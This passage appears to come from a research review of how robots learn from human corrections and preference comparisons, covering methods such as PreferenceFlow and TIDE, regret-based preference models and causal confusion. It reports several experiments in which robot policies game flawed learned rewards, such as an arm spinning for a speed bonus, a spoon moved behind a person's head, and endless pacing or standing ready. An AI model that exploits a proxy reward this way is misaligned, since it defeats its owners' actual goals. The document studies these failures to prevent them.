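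In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach, but a person steers the robot by drawing points and lines on the camera image, which requires no special controller. They warn that even successful attempts steered this way may contain wobbles, repeated grasps and detours, so they retrain only on attempts that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take much longer than those demonstrations.

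### Scoring the person's movement against the robot's

Xia and colleagues gave up on pairs because the robot can't return to an earlier moment. But software can compute the actions the policy would have taken at that moment without the robot carrying them out. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn takeovers into comparisons. For every chunk of ten consecutive human actions, it generates a chunk with the frozen policy from the same starting situation and labels the human chunk as better. Successive chunks overlap, so an unbroken three-second takeover at 30 actions per second provides 81 pairs.

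A preference network learns from these pairs to give each chunk a score F, using the Bradley–Terry model. In principle, the best adapted policy would be the base policy reweighted exponentially by this score, as in the earlier formula, but the software can't sample from that policy directly. Instead, it nudges each step from noise to movement towards a higher score:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\left(v(s, a_t, t) + \lambda \nabla F(s, \hat{a}_1)\right), \qquad \hat{a}_1 = a_t + (1-t)\,v(s, a_t, t)$$

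The network was trained only on finished movements, so the software first estimates the final form, â₁, of the half-finished one. The gradient ∇F is the direction of change that would raise the score fastest, and λ sets how strongly the software pushes the movement that way. Suppose one number in the movement is 0.1 at the halfway point and is changing at a rate of 0.6. Its estimated final value is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the score rises with a slope of 0.5 there and λ is 0.2, the rate becomes 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the number ends up slightly higher.

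A score that ranks pairs correctly can still rise very steeply between the two chunks in a pair, and a steep slope throws the robot's movement off course. Tang and colleagues add two penalties during training. The first penalizes slopes above a limit at the human and robot chunks. The second pushes the slope towards zero near actions from expert demonstrations, so that the software makes little change to actions that are already right.

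They tested the method on a real Franka arm that inserted Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger plugs, with 50 trials per task. The base policy, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Guidance from 50 takeover episodes per task raised this to 90.5 per cent. Removing the penalties had a large effect.

| Training | Success with the same guidance strength | Success with weaker guidance |
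|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 90.5% | not needed |
| No limit on steep slopes | 15% | 81% |
| No penalty near demonstrations | 5% | 74.5% |
| Neither penalty | too unstable to run | 69% |

The last column shows results with the guidance weakened until the robot ran stably. With neither penalty, the guidance had to be so weak that the robot did no better than the base policy.

Relatively few takeovers were enough to help. Success was 78.5 per cent with 10 episodes per task, 83.5 with 20, 87 with 30, 89 with 40 and 90.5 with 50. Takeovers lasted about two to five seconds in total per episode, so the first 10 episodes raised success by 9.5 points with less than a minute of human control per task. That excludes the 50 demonstrations and the time someone spent watching the robot throughout.

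When Tang and colleagues randomly swapped which chunk in a pair counted as better, the robot's success rate fell to 63.5 per cent, below the 69 per cent it achieved without adaptation. That 5.5-point difference could be due to chance, but the 27-point gap between random and correct labels is too large to be. The network still learns slopes from random labels, and the software pushes the robot along them.

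A simpler use of the same scores worked just as well. At each decision, the frozen policy generated five chunks and the robot carried out the one with the highest score, succeeding 92 per cent of the time. This method only selects from movements the base policy generates by itself, so the policy must already have been capable of good insertions and mostly needed help choosing them. That makes it less likely that takeovers taught the robot a new skill in this experiment.

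### An uneven comparison

Copying the same takeovers raised success to 84.5 per cent, whereas copying didn't help in Xia and colleagues' tests. The two experiments used different policies and tasks, so it isn't clear why the results differ. PreferenceFlow succeeded 12 more times in 200 trials than copying did, a difference that could be due to chance.

FlowDAgger reached 78.5 per cent in the same experiment, 12 points less than PreferenceFlow, but it could use less of the data. This version of FlowDAgger could reverse only complete chunks of 50 actions, which last 1.7 seconds at 30 actions per second. Some episodes contained several short takeovers, and FlowDAgger couldn't use any shorter than a chunk. PreferenceFlow could use any takeover of at least ten actions. It also used the 50 demonstrations for its second penalty, and without that penalty it reached only 74.5 per cent, less than FlowDAgger.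 The experiment therefore doesn't show that preferring a correction is better than reversing it into noise.

In every pair, the preferred chunk comes from a person and the rejected chunk from the robot, so a network could rank all the pairs correctly by recognising how people move. An operator might move more smoothly than the policy, for example, or pause before contact. The robot would then learn to imitate her style without learning how to insert a plug.

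PreferenceFlow's scoring network is designed to prevent this by scoring each of the ten actions separately and averaging the results. When Tang and colleagues had the network process all ten together, success fell from 90.5 to 77 per cent. Their hypothesis is that the network may have picked up on the overall style of human control, but the test doesn't show what it had learned.

### Stepping in before the mistake

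An operator who waits for a mistake before taking over has to undo it first, so her correction contains both a recovery and the movement she wanted. A robot that learns from many such corrections may start to recover from mistakes it hasn't made. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset that shows the operator the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement as coloured trails in the room, so she can take over before the robot does anything wrong.

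While the operator steers, the policy keeps planning and the headset keeps showing its plans. The software treats each plan she overrides as worse than what the robot actually does next. It also takes her letting go as a sign that the latest plan is acceptable, and doesn't use that plan as a bad example.

Jiang and colleagues trained policies to copy either ordinary corrections or corrections made with the headset, then counted unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful attempts with each kind. The robots made 214 of these movements after training on ordinary corrections, or nearly two per attempt, and 21 after training on headset corrections.

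Success also depended on how the software used the corrections. The unadapted policies succeeded 16 per cent of the time, averaged over four real tasks. With five correction episodes per task, the average success rates were as follows.

| How the operator corrected the robot | Copying | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with a preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

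Previews alone made little difference to copying but helped preference training a great deal. Mixed corrections were the best data for copying and by far the worst for preference training, which left the robot performing worse than the unadapted policy, with success rates of 0 to 20 per cent on individual tasks. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result. Perhaps the two kinds of correction favour opposite movements in similar situations, one backing away from an object and the other approaching it. A manufacturer would need to know how the members of a household had made their corrections before it could safely combine them.

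### When the person's action isn't better

All these methods assume that the person acted better than the robot would have. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this by having eight experienced robot operators supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. A reference function estimated how much each action helped to complete the task. By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, compared with about 50 per cent for choosing at random. The participants tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. They may have been right that it needed help, even when their next action was no better than the robot's.

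More complicated robots are even harder to control. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad data. It cites evidence that when a person takes control, a mismatch between their pose and the robot's can cause a sudden jump.

A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a good action if its software has no information about the reason for it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes pulling a robot back for safety from showing it how to finish a task. Suppose a robot's owner pulls its arm away from the stove because her child has walked into the kitchen. If the software copies her action, it may learn to avoid the stove. If it learns only that continuing was worse at that moment, it makes a smaller mistake, but it still hasn't learned that the child was the reason.

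Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, reduce the influence of corrections that have stopped being useful. Their robot learns by trial and error from a signal that tells it whether it completed the task. It also learns to move towards the person's actions and away from its own rejected ones. The strength of this second effect depends on the situation, and after a takeover its target is

$$\beta = \sigma\left(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{robot}})\right)$$

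where Q estimates how likely an action is to lead to success and a_robot is what the policy would do now. As the robot's own actions improve, β falls and the correction counts for less. In situations where nobody took over, training pushes β towards zero.

Working without human help, a real arm trained this way pressed a bell in every trial, pushed a ball successfully in 70 per cent of trials and moved a sandbag in 68 per cent. The best alternative achieved 100, 46 and 66 per cent. When the robot did not learn from the success signal, it pressed the bell in only 34 per cent of trials.

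Mo and colleagues then tested corrections in which people only moved the robot out of danger, without showing it how to continue towards the goal. Success on the sandbag task fell from 68 to 52 per cent for their method, which treats the takeover as a preference, and from 66 to 30 per cent for SiLRI, the method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025). SiLRI partly copies the person's actions, which makes little sense when the person only meant to get the robot away from danger.

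*AutoIntervene* (2026) reports that operators may also keep control after the robot has recovered, so the recording includes actions the policy could already have managed. For a method that copies the operator's actions, these extra actions dilute the useful part of the correction. They would do more harm in PreferenceFlow's pairs, because the software would mark the robot's plans as worse even after they had become good.

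### Why fewer takeovers may not mean a better robot

Researchers often present a falling takeover rate as a sign of progress. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method. But ARMADA needed more takeovers than the earlier method in the first round, so its rate had further to fall.

The takeover rate depends on the operator as well as the robot. If a robot would fail in 30 per cent of its attempts and the operator catches every failure in time, she takes over in 30 per cent of attempts. If she gets tired and catches only half the failures, the rate falls to 15 per cent, although the robot hasn't improved. When researchers measure the share of time under human control, a slower robot can look better, because five seconds of help is a quarter of a 20-second attempt but a tenth of a 50-second one.

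Instructions to operators can also change the takeover rate. Under the guidelines in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, operators should let an attempt run out of time without intervening once the robot has gone badly wrong. After five failures in a row, they should control the whole next attempt. The takeover rate could therefore be zero for five attempts and 100 per cent for the sixth, with no change in the robot's skill.

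Success rates recorded during training overstate the robot's ability because they count the person's help as the robot's success. *Physical AI* recommends recording any attempt that includes a takeover as assisted, even if the robot finishes it alone.

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, measure human control time separately from the robot's unassisted performance. Their system, TIDE, updates the robot's policy while people are still supervising it. In a session where the robot learned to insert a screwdriver bit, the share of time under human control fell, but Gu and colleagues state that this doesn't measure what the robot can do alone. They tested that with 20 attempts per task from fixed starting positions, with nobody able to take over.

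In those tests, TIDE did better than the original policy and better than training on additional demonstrations. It did about as well as a policy that stayed fixed during the session and learned from the corrections afterwards. The two completed the bit insertion equally often, and TIDE was ahead by only one or two attempts out of 20 on the other three tasks. Its main advantage is that the robot improves during the session, which takes less than an hour.

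TIDE also learns from the robot's own actions. In the bit-insertion session, people controlled the robot for about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes. The software labels each chunk by whether a person or the policy produced it, and discards chunks that mix the two. The labels don't record how well the person or policy acted. The robot's average progress on the task was 80 per cent with the labels, 65 per cent without them, and 67.5 per cent when it learned only from the session's human chunks. However, TIDE keeps only successful attempts, so it learns nothing from failures that people couldn't rescue.

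### From one correction to a whole task

A good correction may do little for a long task. If a job has ten stages and the robot completes each one 90 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole job 35 per cent of the time. A correction that perfects one stage raises that only to 39 per cent. Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks grew longer, because the robot had to act correctly through a longer series of uncertain interactions.

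A correction that helps now can cause trouble later. PreferenceFlow compares chunks that last a third of a second, and Tang and colleagues give no guarantee that choosing the better chunk each time will improve a long task. For example, someone might twist a plug to get it past the edge of a socket and leave the cable too tight for the next connection. The twist would count as an improvement because the comparison ends long before the robot reaches for the second plug.

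## Why a preference is not a reward

Suppose a robot carrying a mug to a table loses 1 point per step, and 5 more if it spills. It scores highest by arriving quickly. If it gained 1 point per step instead, with the same penalty for spilling, it would score highest by never arriving. To find out which reward matches the owner's wishes, the software asks her to choose between two three-step clips at a time. A clean clip totals −3 under the first reward and 3 under the second, and a clip with a spill totals −8 under the first and −2 under the second. The difference is 5 points under both, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose the clean clip 99.3 per cent of the time whichever reward is right. Two clean clips tie under both rewards, so her choices between these clips cannot show which reward matches her wishes.

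Adding a constant c to the reward for each step adds 3c to both totals, and the model uses only the difference between them, so asking more questions doesn't help determine c. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain that this matters whenever attempts at a task can differ in length, as they can in most household jobs. If every attempt had the same number of steps, the constant would be harmless because it would change every total by the same amount.

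### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The usual model assumes that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a clip ξ with L steps is the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$\text{return}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions in a clip instead. Let V*(s) be the highest total the robot could still earn from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the highest total it could earn if it took action a first. The clip's regret is

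$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Each term is the cost of one decision, which is zero if the action was the best available. When chance plays no part, the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\text{return}(\xi) + V^*(s_L)\right)$$

The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with its regret, so under this model people tend to choose the clip with less regret.

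Their example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car is heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If a crash deducts 50 points and a scrape deducts 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
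| Best possible total from the start of the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the end of the clip | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose the car that is about to crash 73 per cent of the time, because the crash happens after the clip ends. The regret model predicts that they will almost always choose the car that escapes. Similarly, inserting a plug neatly but leaving its cable too tight for the next connection has a good partial return but high regret.

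The two models agree if both clips start in the same situation, both run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole attempts for this reason when it simulates human answers. But an answer about a whole attempt doesn't show which step led to the preference.

### What unlimited answers determine

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues imagine an infinite set of answers that covers every possible pair of clips of a given length and follows the model exactly. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that best fits these answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward function. The reward values can differ, since doubling every reward doesn't change how the robot should behave.

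The regret model is identifiable. The proof relies on regret never falling below zero, and reaching zero only when every decision in a clip is optimal. Unlimited answers rank all the clips by regret, and the clips at the top are exactly those with zero regret. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, so they determine the optimal policies. Any other reward function that produces the same answers produces the same ranking, and therefore the same optimal policies.

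The partial return model fails in three settings, including the opening example, where attempts can vary in length but the two clips in each pair are the same length.

Inferring a reward from preferences can also fail when people never make mistakes. Suppose the robot can carry plates in two safe trips, worth 0 points, or in one tall stack, which is equally likely to save time or to fall and lose 10 points. An owner who judges by outcomes prefers a successful stack to two trips, and two trips to broken plates. She gives these answers whether the time saved is worth 9 points or 11, but the robot should carry the stack only if the time saved is worth more than 10. Under the regret model, her answers would distinguish the two cases, because she would prefer the better decision even in a clip where it turned out badly. That would be hard for someone looking at broken plates.

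Single-step clips cause the remaining failure because they contain no information about how much the owner discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot can earn 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, waiting is worth 2.43 points and is the better choice. If each step halves the value, waiting is worth only 0.75 points. A single-step clip has the same partial return in both cases.

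In the plates example, the owner's mistakes can help, because under the Bradley–Terry model the error rate can be used to estimate the size of the reward gap between two clips. But measuring that rate would take an enormous number of answers. The owner would wrongly choose two trips over a successful stack about once in 8,100 answers if the time saved were worth 9 points, and about once in 60,000 if it were worth 11. The method also relies on errors having exactly this pattern, which Knox and colleagues call an undesirable crutch.

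### Rewards that human data cannot tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. If people judge clips by partial return with Bradley–Terry errors, and can compare clips of any length, including an empty one, then unlimited answers determine the reward for every possible step. Comparing a single step with an empty clip shows whether that step has positive or negative reward, which settles the opening example.

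If people compare only whole attempts, their choices can't distinguish between some reward functions. For example, giving the robot 4 points whenever it enters the kitchen and taking away 4 whenever it leaves doesn't change the total for any attempt that starts and ends outside the kitchen. This is called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so a robot can safely learn a reward that differs from the correct one only in this way.

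Other hidden differences become harmful when the robot moves to new surroundings. Suppose a mug placed on a damp shelf slips half the time. If a mug that stays put is worth 4 points and one that slips is worth −2, using the shelf is worth 1 point on average. Swapping the two values gives the same average, so the regret model can't distinguish the two rewards, because it scores the decision by its average result. On a dry shelf where mugs slip only 10 per cent of the time, the true reward averages 3.4 points but the swapped one averages −1.4, so a robot that learned the swapped reward would avoid a good shelf.

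Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Data that depend only on such averages place essentially no limit on the learned reward wherever the new surroundings behave differently. The proof assumes that the reward depends on where each step leads, and it allows any such reward, however strange, whereas software that learns weights for a few sensible features can go wrong in far fewer ways.

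The theorems also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that comparisons can produce useful policies, but that they determine the reward only in part, and only for the kinds of behaviour that people compared.

### What people chose

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a simulated grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for doing poorly on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

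The regret model predicted these answers better. Its average prediction loss was 0.573, compared with 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for a coin toss. It typically assigned a probability of about 56 per cent to the answer a person chose, compared with 54 per cent for partial return, so both models left much of what people chose unexplained. The best-fitting combination of regret's components gave almost equal weight to the reward within the clip and the prospects at its end, and about half as much to the prospects at its start.

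They then used the answers to learn rewards and computed the best policy for each learned reward. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. They also tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps, where the regret model did as well as the partial return model at some sample sizes and better at the rest. Nothing on these maps was random, so they don't test the problem with the damp shelf.

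The partial return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra answers to help it. Their first 1,437 answers included no clips that ended early. With those answers alone, the partial return model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. Removing only the early-ending clips from the full set gave the same two scores. Without those clips, the answers didn't show whether each move cost money or earned it, as in the opening example.

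Clips that end early help because the software assigns zero reward to the time after a task ends, so a clip that ends after one move has fewer moves that count toward its total reward than one that continues for three. But if an owner expects the robot to start the washing-up once it has delivered the mug, the time after delivery is valuable to her.

The regret model also learned faster in simulation, where each model learned from answers that followed its own formula. With 30 answers per map, it led to near-optimal driving on 83 of 100 maps, compared with 73 for partial return. With 3,000 answers per map, the figures were 96 and 91. So even if people did judge clips by partial return, a robot might need more answers from them than if they judged by regret.

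### Mistaking good decisions for rewards

If people judge by regret but the software assumes partial return, the score it learns for each step isn't a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it is an estimate of the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so it equals the negative of the regret for a single step.

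Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so the highest possible total is also zero, and the robot can reach it only by choosing an optimal action every time. The robot may also learn faster, because it finds out immediately whether a step was good instead of waiting for the result. This may explain why methods based on partial return often work well even though people don't seem to judge that way.

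Errors in the estimate cause the trouble, especially the undetermined constant. Suppose the robot should reach the table as quickly as possible, and each step loses it 1 point. A step towards the table has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2 because it wastes one step and requires another to undo it. If the software learns both advantages 1.5 points too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. Pacing back and forth then earns 1 point for every two steps, so the robot can collect points forever without delivering the mug. If the learned advantages were too low, a robot whose job had no natural end might stop as soon as it could.

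The robot could avoid this by taking the action with the highest score at each step, without adding up future scores. In the example, it would compare 1.5 with −0.5 and walk to the table. But if the owner had judged by partial return, the scores would be real rewards, and always taking the largest immediate one would be short-sighted.

Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 simulated runs, all with answers generated by the regret model. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which approach would do better from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the task was supposed to end. Including what happens after a task ends brought the highest score in each state closer to zero but didn't completely remove the bias.

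*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more serious failure. In household terms, a robot earns 100 points for serving breakfast and then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can serve another. Just before serving, it has to stand ready with a mug, which loses it 1 point per step. Its owner likes clips of the robot standing ready because she knows breakfast is coming. If the software estimates from her feedback that standing ready is worth even 5 points per step, the robot scores highest by that estimate if it stands there forever, because serving breakfast earns only about 0.1 points per step on average over the long wait. By the true reward, the robot then loses 1 point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

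Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited answers. If people compare single steps from the same state and choose based on what they expect to happen afterwards, software that assumes partial return learns the value of each state, plus a constant, as its reward. The mistake is more harmful here than in the work of Knox and colleagues, largely because the learned reward depends only on the robot's state. The robot gets the same high reward for standing ready whether or not it goes on to serve breakfast. The optimal advantage also depends on the action, so it would penalise the robot for standing still.

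### When people don't know the best move

To judge by regret, a person has to recognise good decisions. Someone who has never watched a robot arm insert a plug may not know whether a slow, tilted approach is a clever technique or the start of a failure. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they chose a task in which bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were often hard to find. The regret model still did better. However, they had excluded almost two thirds of the participants, mostly for misunderstanding the task, so the study provides little evidence about novices.

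*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a mistaken belief can lead to the wrong reward. In its example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure to its right. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. If the software is programmed with the grid's actual rules and the assumption that she knows them, it will infer from her preference that she values something on the left.

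Their alternative is the bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_L)$$

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which can be wrong. The software learns V and the reward separately, so it can attribute her choice to a false belief about the left edge instead of a liking for it. Under the method's assumptions, this recovers a reward that matches her goals. It also works if she judges by partial return, whereas the partial return model doesn't generally work if she judges by bootstrapped return. The drawback is that the software has to infer both what she wants and what she expects from the same answers.

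Researchers have not yet settled on a replacement for partial return. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that regret-based learning treats every clip as though an optimal policy had produced it, and proposes accounting for the policy that actually did. *SP3O* (2026) uses a score between partial return and regret, arguing that people can infer some of what will happen next from watching a clip. The Adroit labels that mostly contradicted the benchmark's reward would be a good test for these models.

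### Changing the question instead of the formula

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways, mostly in the same delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught them to calculate it themselves, or changed only the wording of the question. Instead of the usual "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes (to encourage judgements by partial return) or which path reflected better decision-making (to encourage judgements by regret).

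| Method | People per group | Intended standard | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39–42 | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the score | 42–43 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | 10 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
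| Training, then a new game | 10 | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

A real owner can't be shown the score, because that requires already knowing the reward. Owners can be trained, but training can backfire. People trained to judge by partial return in the original game followed that formula more closely, yet the software learned worse rewards from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem, in which the formula leaves the reward undetermined even when people follow it closely.

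Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculations tired them. They reported more difficulty concentrating than people trained to use partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained to use it.

Rewording takes the least effort of the methods, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, intending to draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores whether the van came out of a lucky exit.

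Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future studies could ask about outcomes and decisions separately. They haven't tested this, and they leave robots to future work. In the plates example, the owner could say that she prefers an intact stack to a broken one, and also whether carrying the stack was a sensible risk. The two answers together contain more information than either alone, but she would need some idea of how often a stack falls to judge the risk.

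## Learning the wrong reason for a preference

A robot can learn from a comparison which behaviour its owner prefers, but not why. Suppose a robot fetches boxes for a child's toys. In every pair of clips its owner watches, it picks up a large red box in one and a small blue box in the other. She always prefers the large red one, because the toys fit in it. A reward function that scores size predicts all her answers, and so does one that scores redness. Each answer supports both equally, so even a thousand answers can't favour one over the other. If she later buys a large blue box and a small red one, a robot that learned redness will fetch the wrong box.

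A single question comparing a large blue box with a small red one would resolve this ambiguity, unlike those that remain after unlimited answers. But nothing prompts the software to generate that question. Engineers usually test a reward model on answers kept out of its training, and if the large box is red in those too, a model that learned redness will pass.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, tested it in simulation with cubes. A reward model working from images predicted 83 per cent of preferences correctly on new pairs with the familiar colours. With the colours swapped, it predicted 17 per cent correctly, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so the model had mostly learned to rely on colour.

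This mistake is known as causal confusion, and robots that copy demonstrations can make it too. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), the person cares only about a cup, but the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at a nearby bowl. It then fails when someone moves the bowl.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem in preference learning. Its three main tasks were simulated: a jointed arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on someone's arm. For each task, the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of a skilled policy's actions with random ones, producing attempts of very different quality. A program then compared every pair of attempts using the true reward. With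 40, 120 and 324 attempts, this produced 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

They trained a small neural network on the answers, then trained a new policy for a million steps to maximise the network's score. The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
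| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can have a low success rate because it failed to learn, so Tien and colleagues checked for this by scoring both policies with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 points and the good one scored 3.4. The bad policy had learned to score well on the learned reward, so its low success rate came from an error in that reward.

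The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, joints moved slightly faster on average in attempts with high rewards, so the network learned to give a small bonus for speed. No arm in those attempts spun very fast, but the new policy could spin the arm fast enough for the small bonus per unit of speed to add up to a large total.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance. The signed distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and negative behind it, so the highest score goes to a spoon behind the person's head. The predictions were so accurate because signed distance equals actual distance in front of the mouth, where nearly all the attempts took place.

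More comparisons raised the success rate for feeding from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent across the three dataset sizes, but barely helped with scratching. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. Causal confusion therefore seems less likely when people care about one thing that the model receives directly as an input.

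### Distractors, noise and hidden information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time, starting with distractors, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. In the reaching task, these included the joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved performance, and the robot did worse as the network received more of them. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the signed distance comes from an input that does affect the reward. A model can still use a relevant input in the wrong way after a designer removes all the irrelevant ones.

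Noise in the answers also harmed the policies more than the reward models' accuracy suggested. One simulated user followed the Bradley–Terry formula and gave the wrong answer less than 3 per cent of the time in the tests where the researchers measured its error rate. The resulting policies did far worse than those trained on perfect answers, although the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was at least as high. One reward model with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent. RoDiF tolerated ten times as many random errors, perhaps because it adjusted a policy that could already do the task. Tien and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, with no existing behaviour to limit the effect of errors in the reward.

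Hidden information had the largest effect. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model's input included the food's location, and 4 per cent of the time when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The failures therefore came from the reward model, which couldn't learn that spilling was bad without information about the food.

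A good scratch requires contact, movement from the last point of contact and limited force, all at once. The network couldn't learn to combine these measurements, even though it had all of them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened.

Two common remedies also failed. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the training data and penalised that behaviour, much as a KL penalty keeps an adapted policy near its base policy. The results got worse because the policy found behaviour that the classifier misclassified as familiar. In a preliminary test, they collected new comparisons during training, adding ten recent attempts in each of 50 rounds. The reward model predicted the new answers well, but the policy still performed poorly.

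### How optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can score most behaviours accurately and still lead the robot to a bad one, because optimisation selects for the highest score. Some behaviours score highly because they are good, and others because the model overrates them. The harder the robot searches, the more overrated behaviours it finds.

Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this effect on simulated robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Their robot starts with a policy copied from recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores each with the reward model, and weights them in proportion to exp(score/λ). It carries out the first action of the weighted average, then plans again. The formula for adapting a base policy uses the same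 reweighting, with β instead of λ. A smaller λ gives high-scoring plans more of the weight.

In one task the robot had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher reward, and 97.6 per cent of the definite answers agreed with the true ranking. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but never with harder search, at any setting of λ from 0.1 down. The copied policy succeeded in all ten runs without any reward model.

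More answers helped in some tasks. With 2,000 simulated comparisons, harder search slightly improved performance on the drawer task, but it cut the true return by two thirds in a task where the robot slid a plate. A hopping robot's performance fell under harder search even when the planner used the true reward, so the reward model can't be the only cause of the drop there.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how large the gap between promised and actual improvement can get. Suppose the planner chooses evenly among the k highest-scoring of N plans, and the model's errors across all N plans have a standard deviation of σ. The true gain can then fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

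$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}$$

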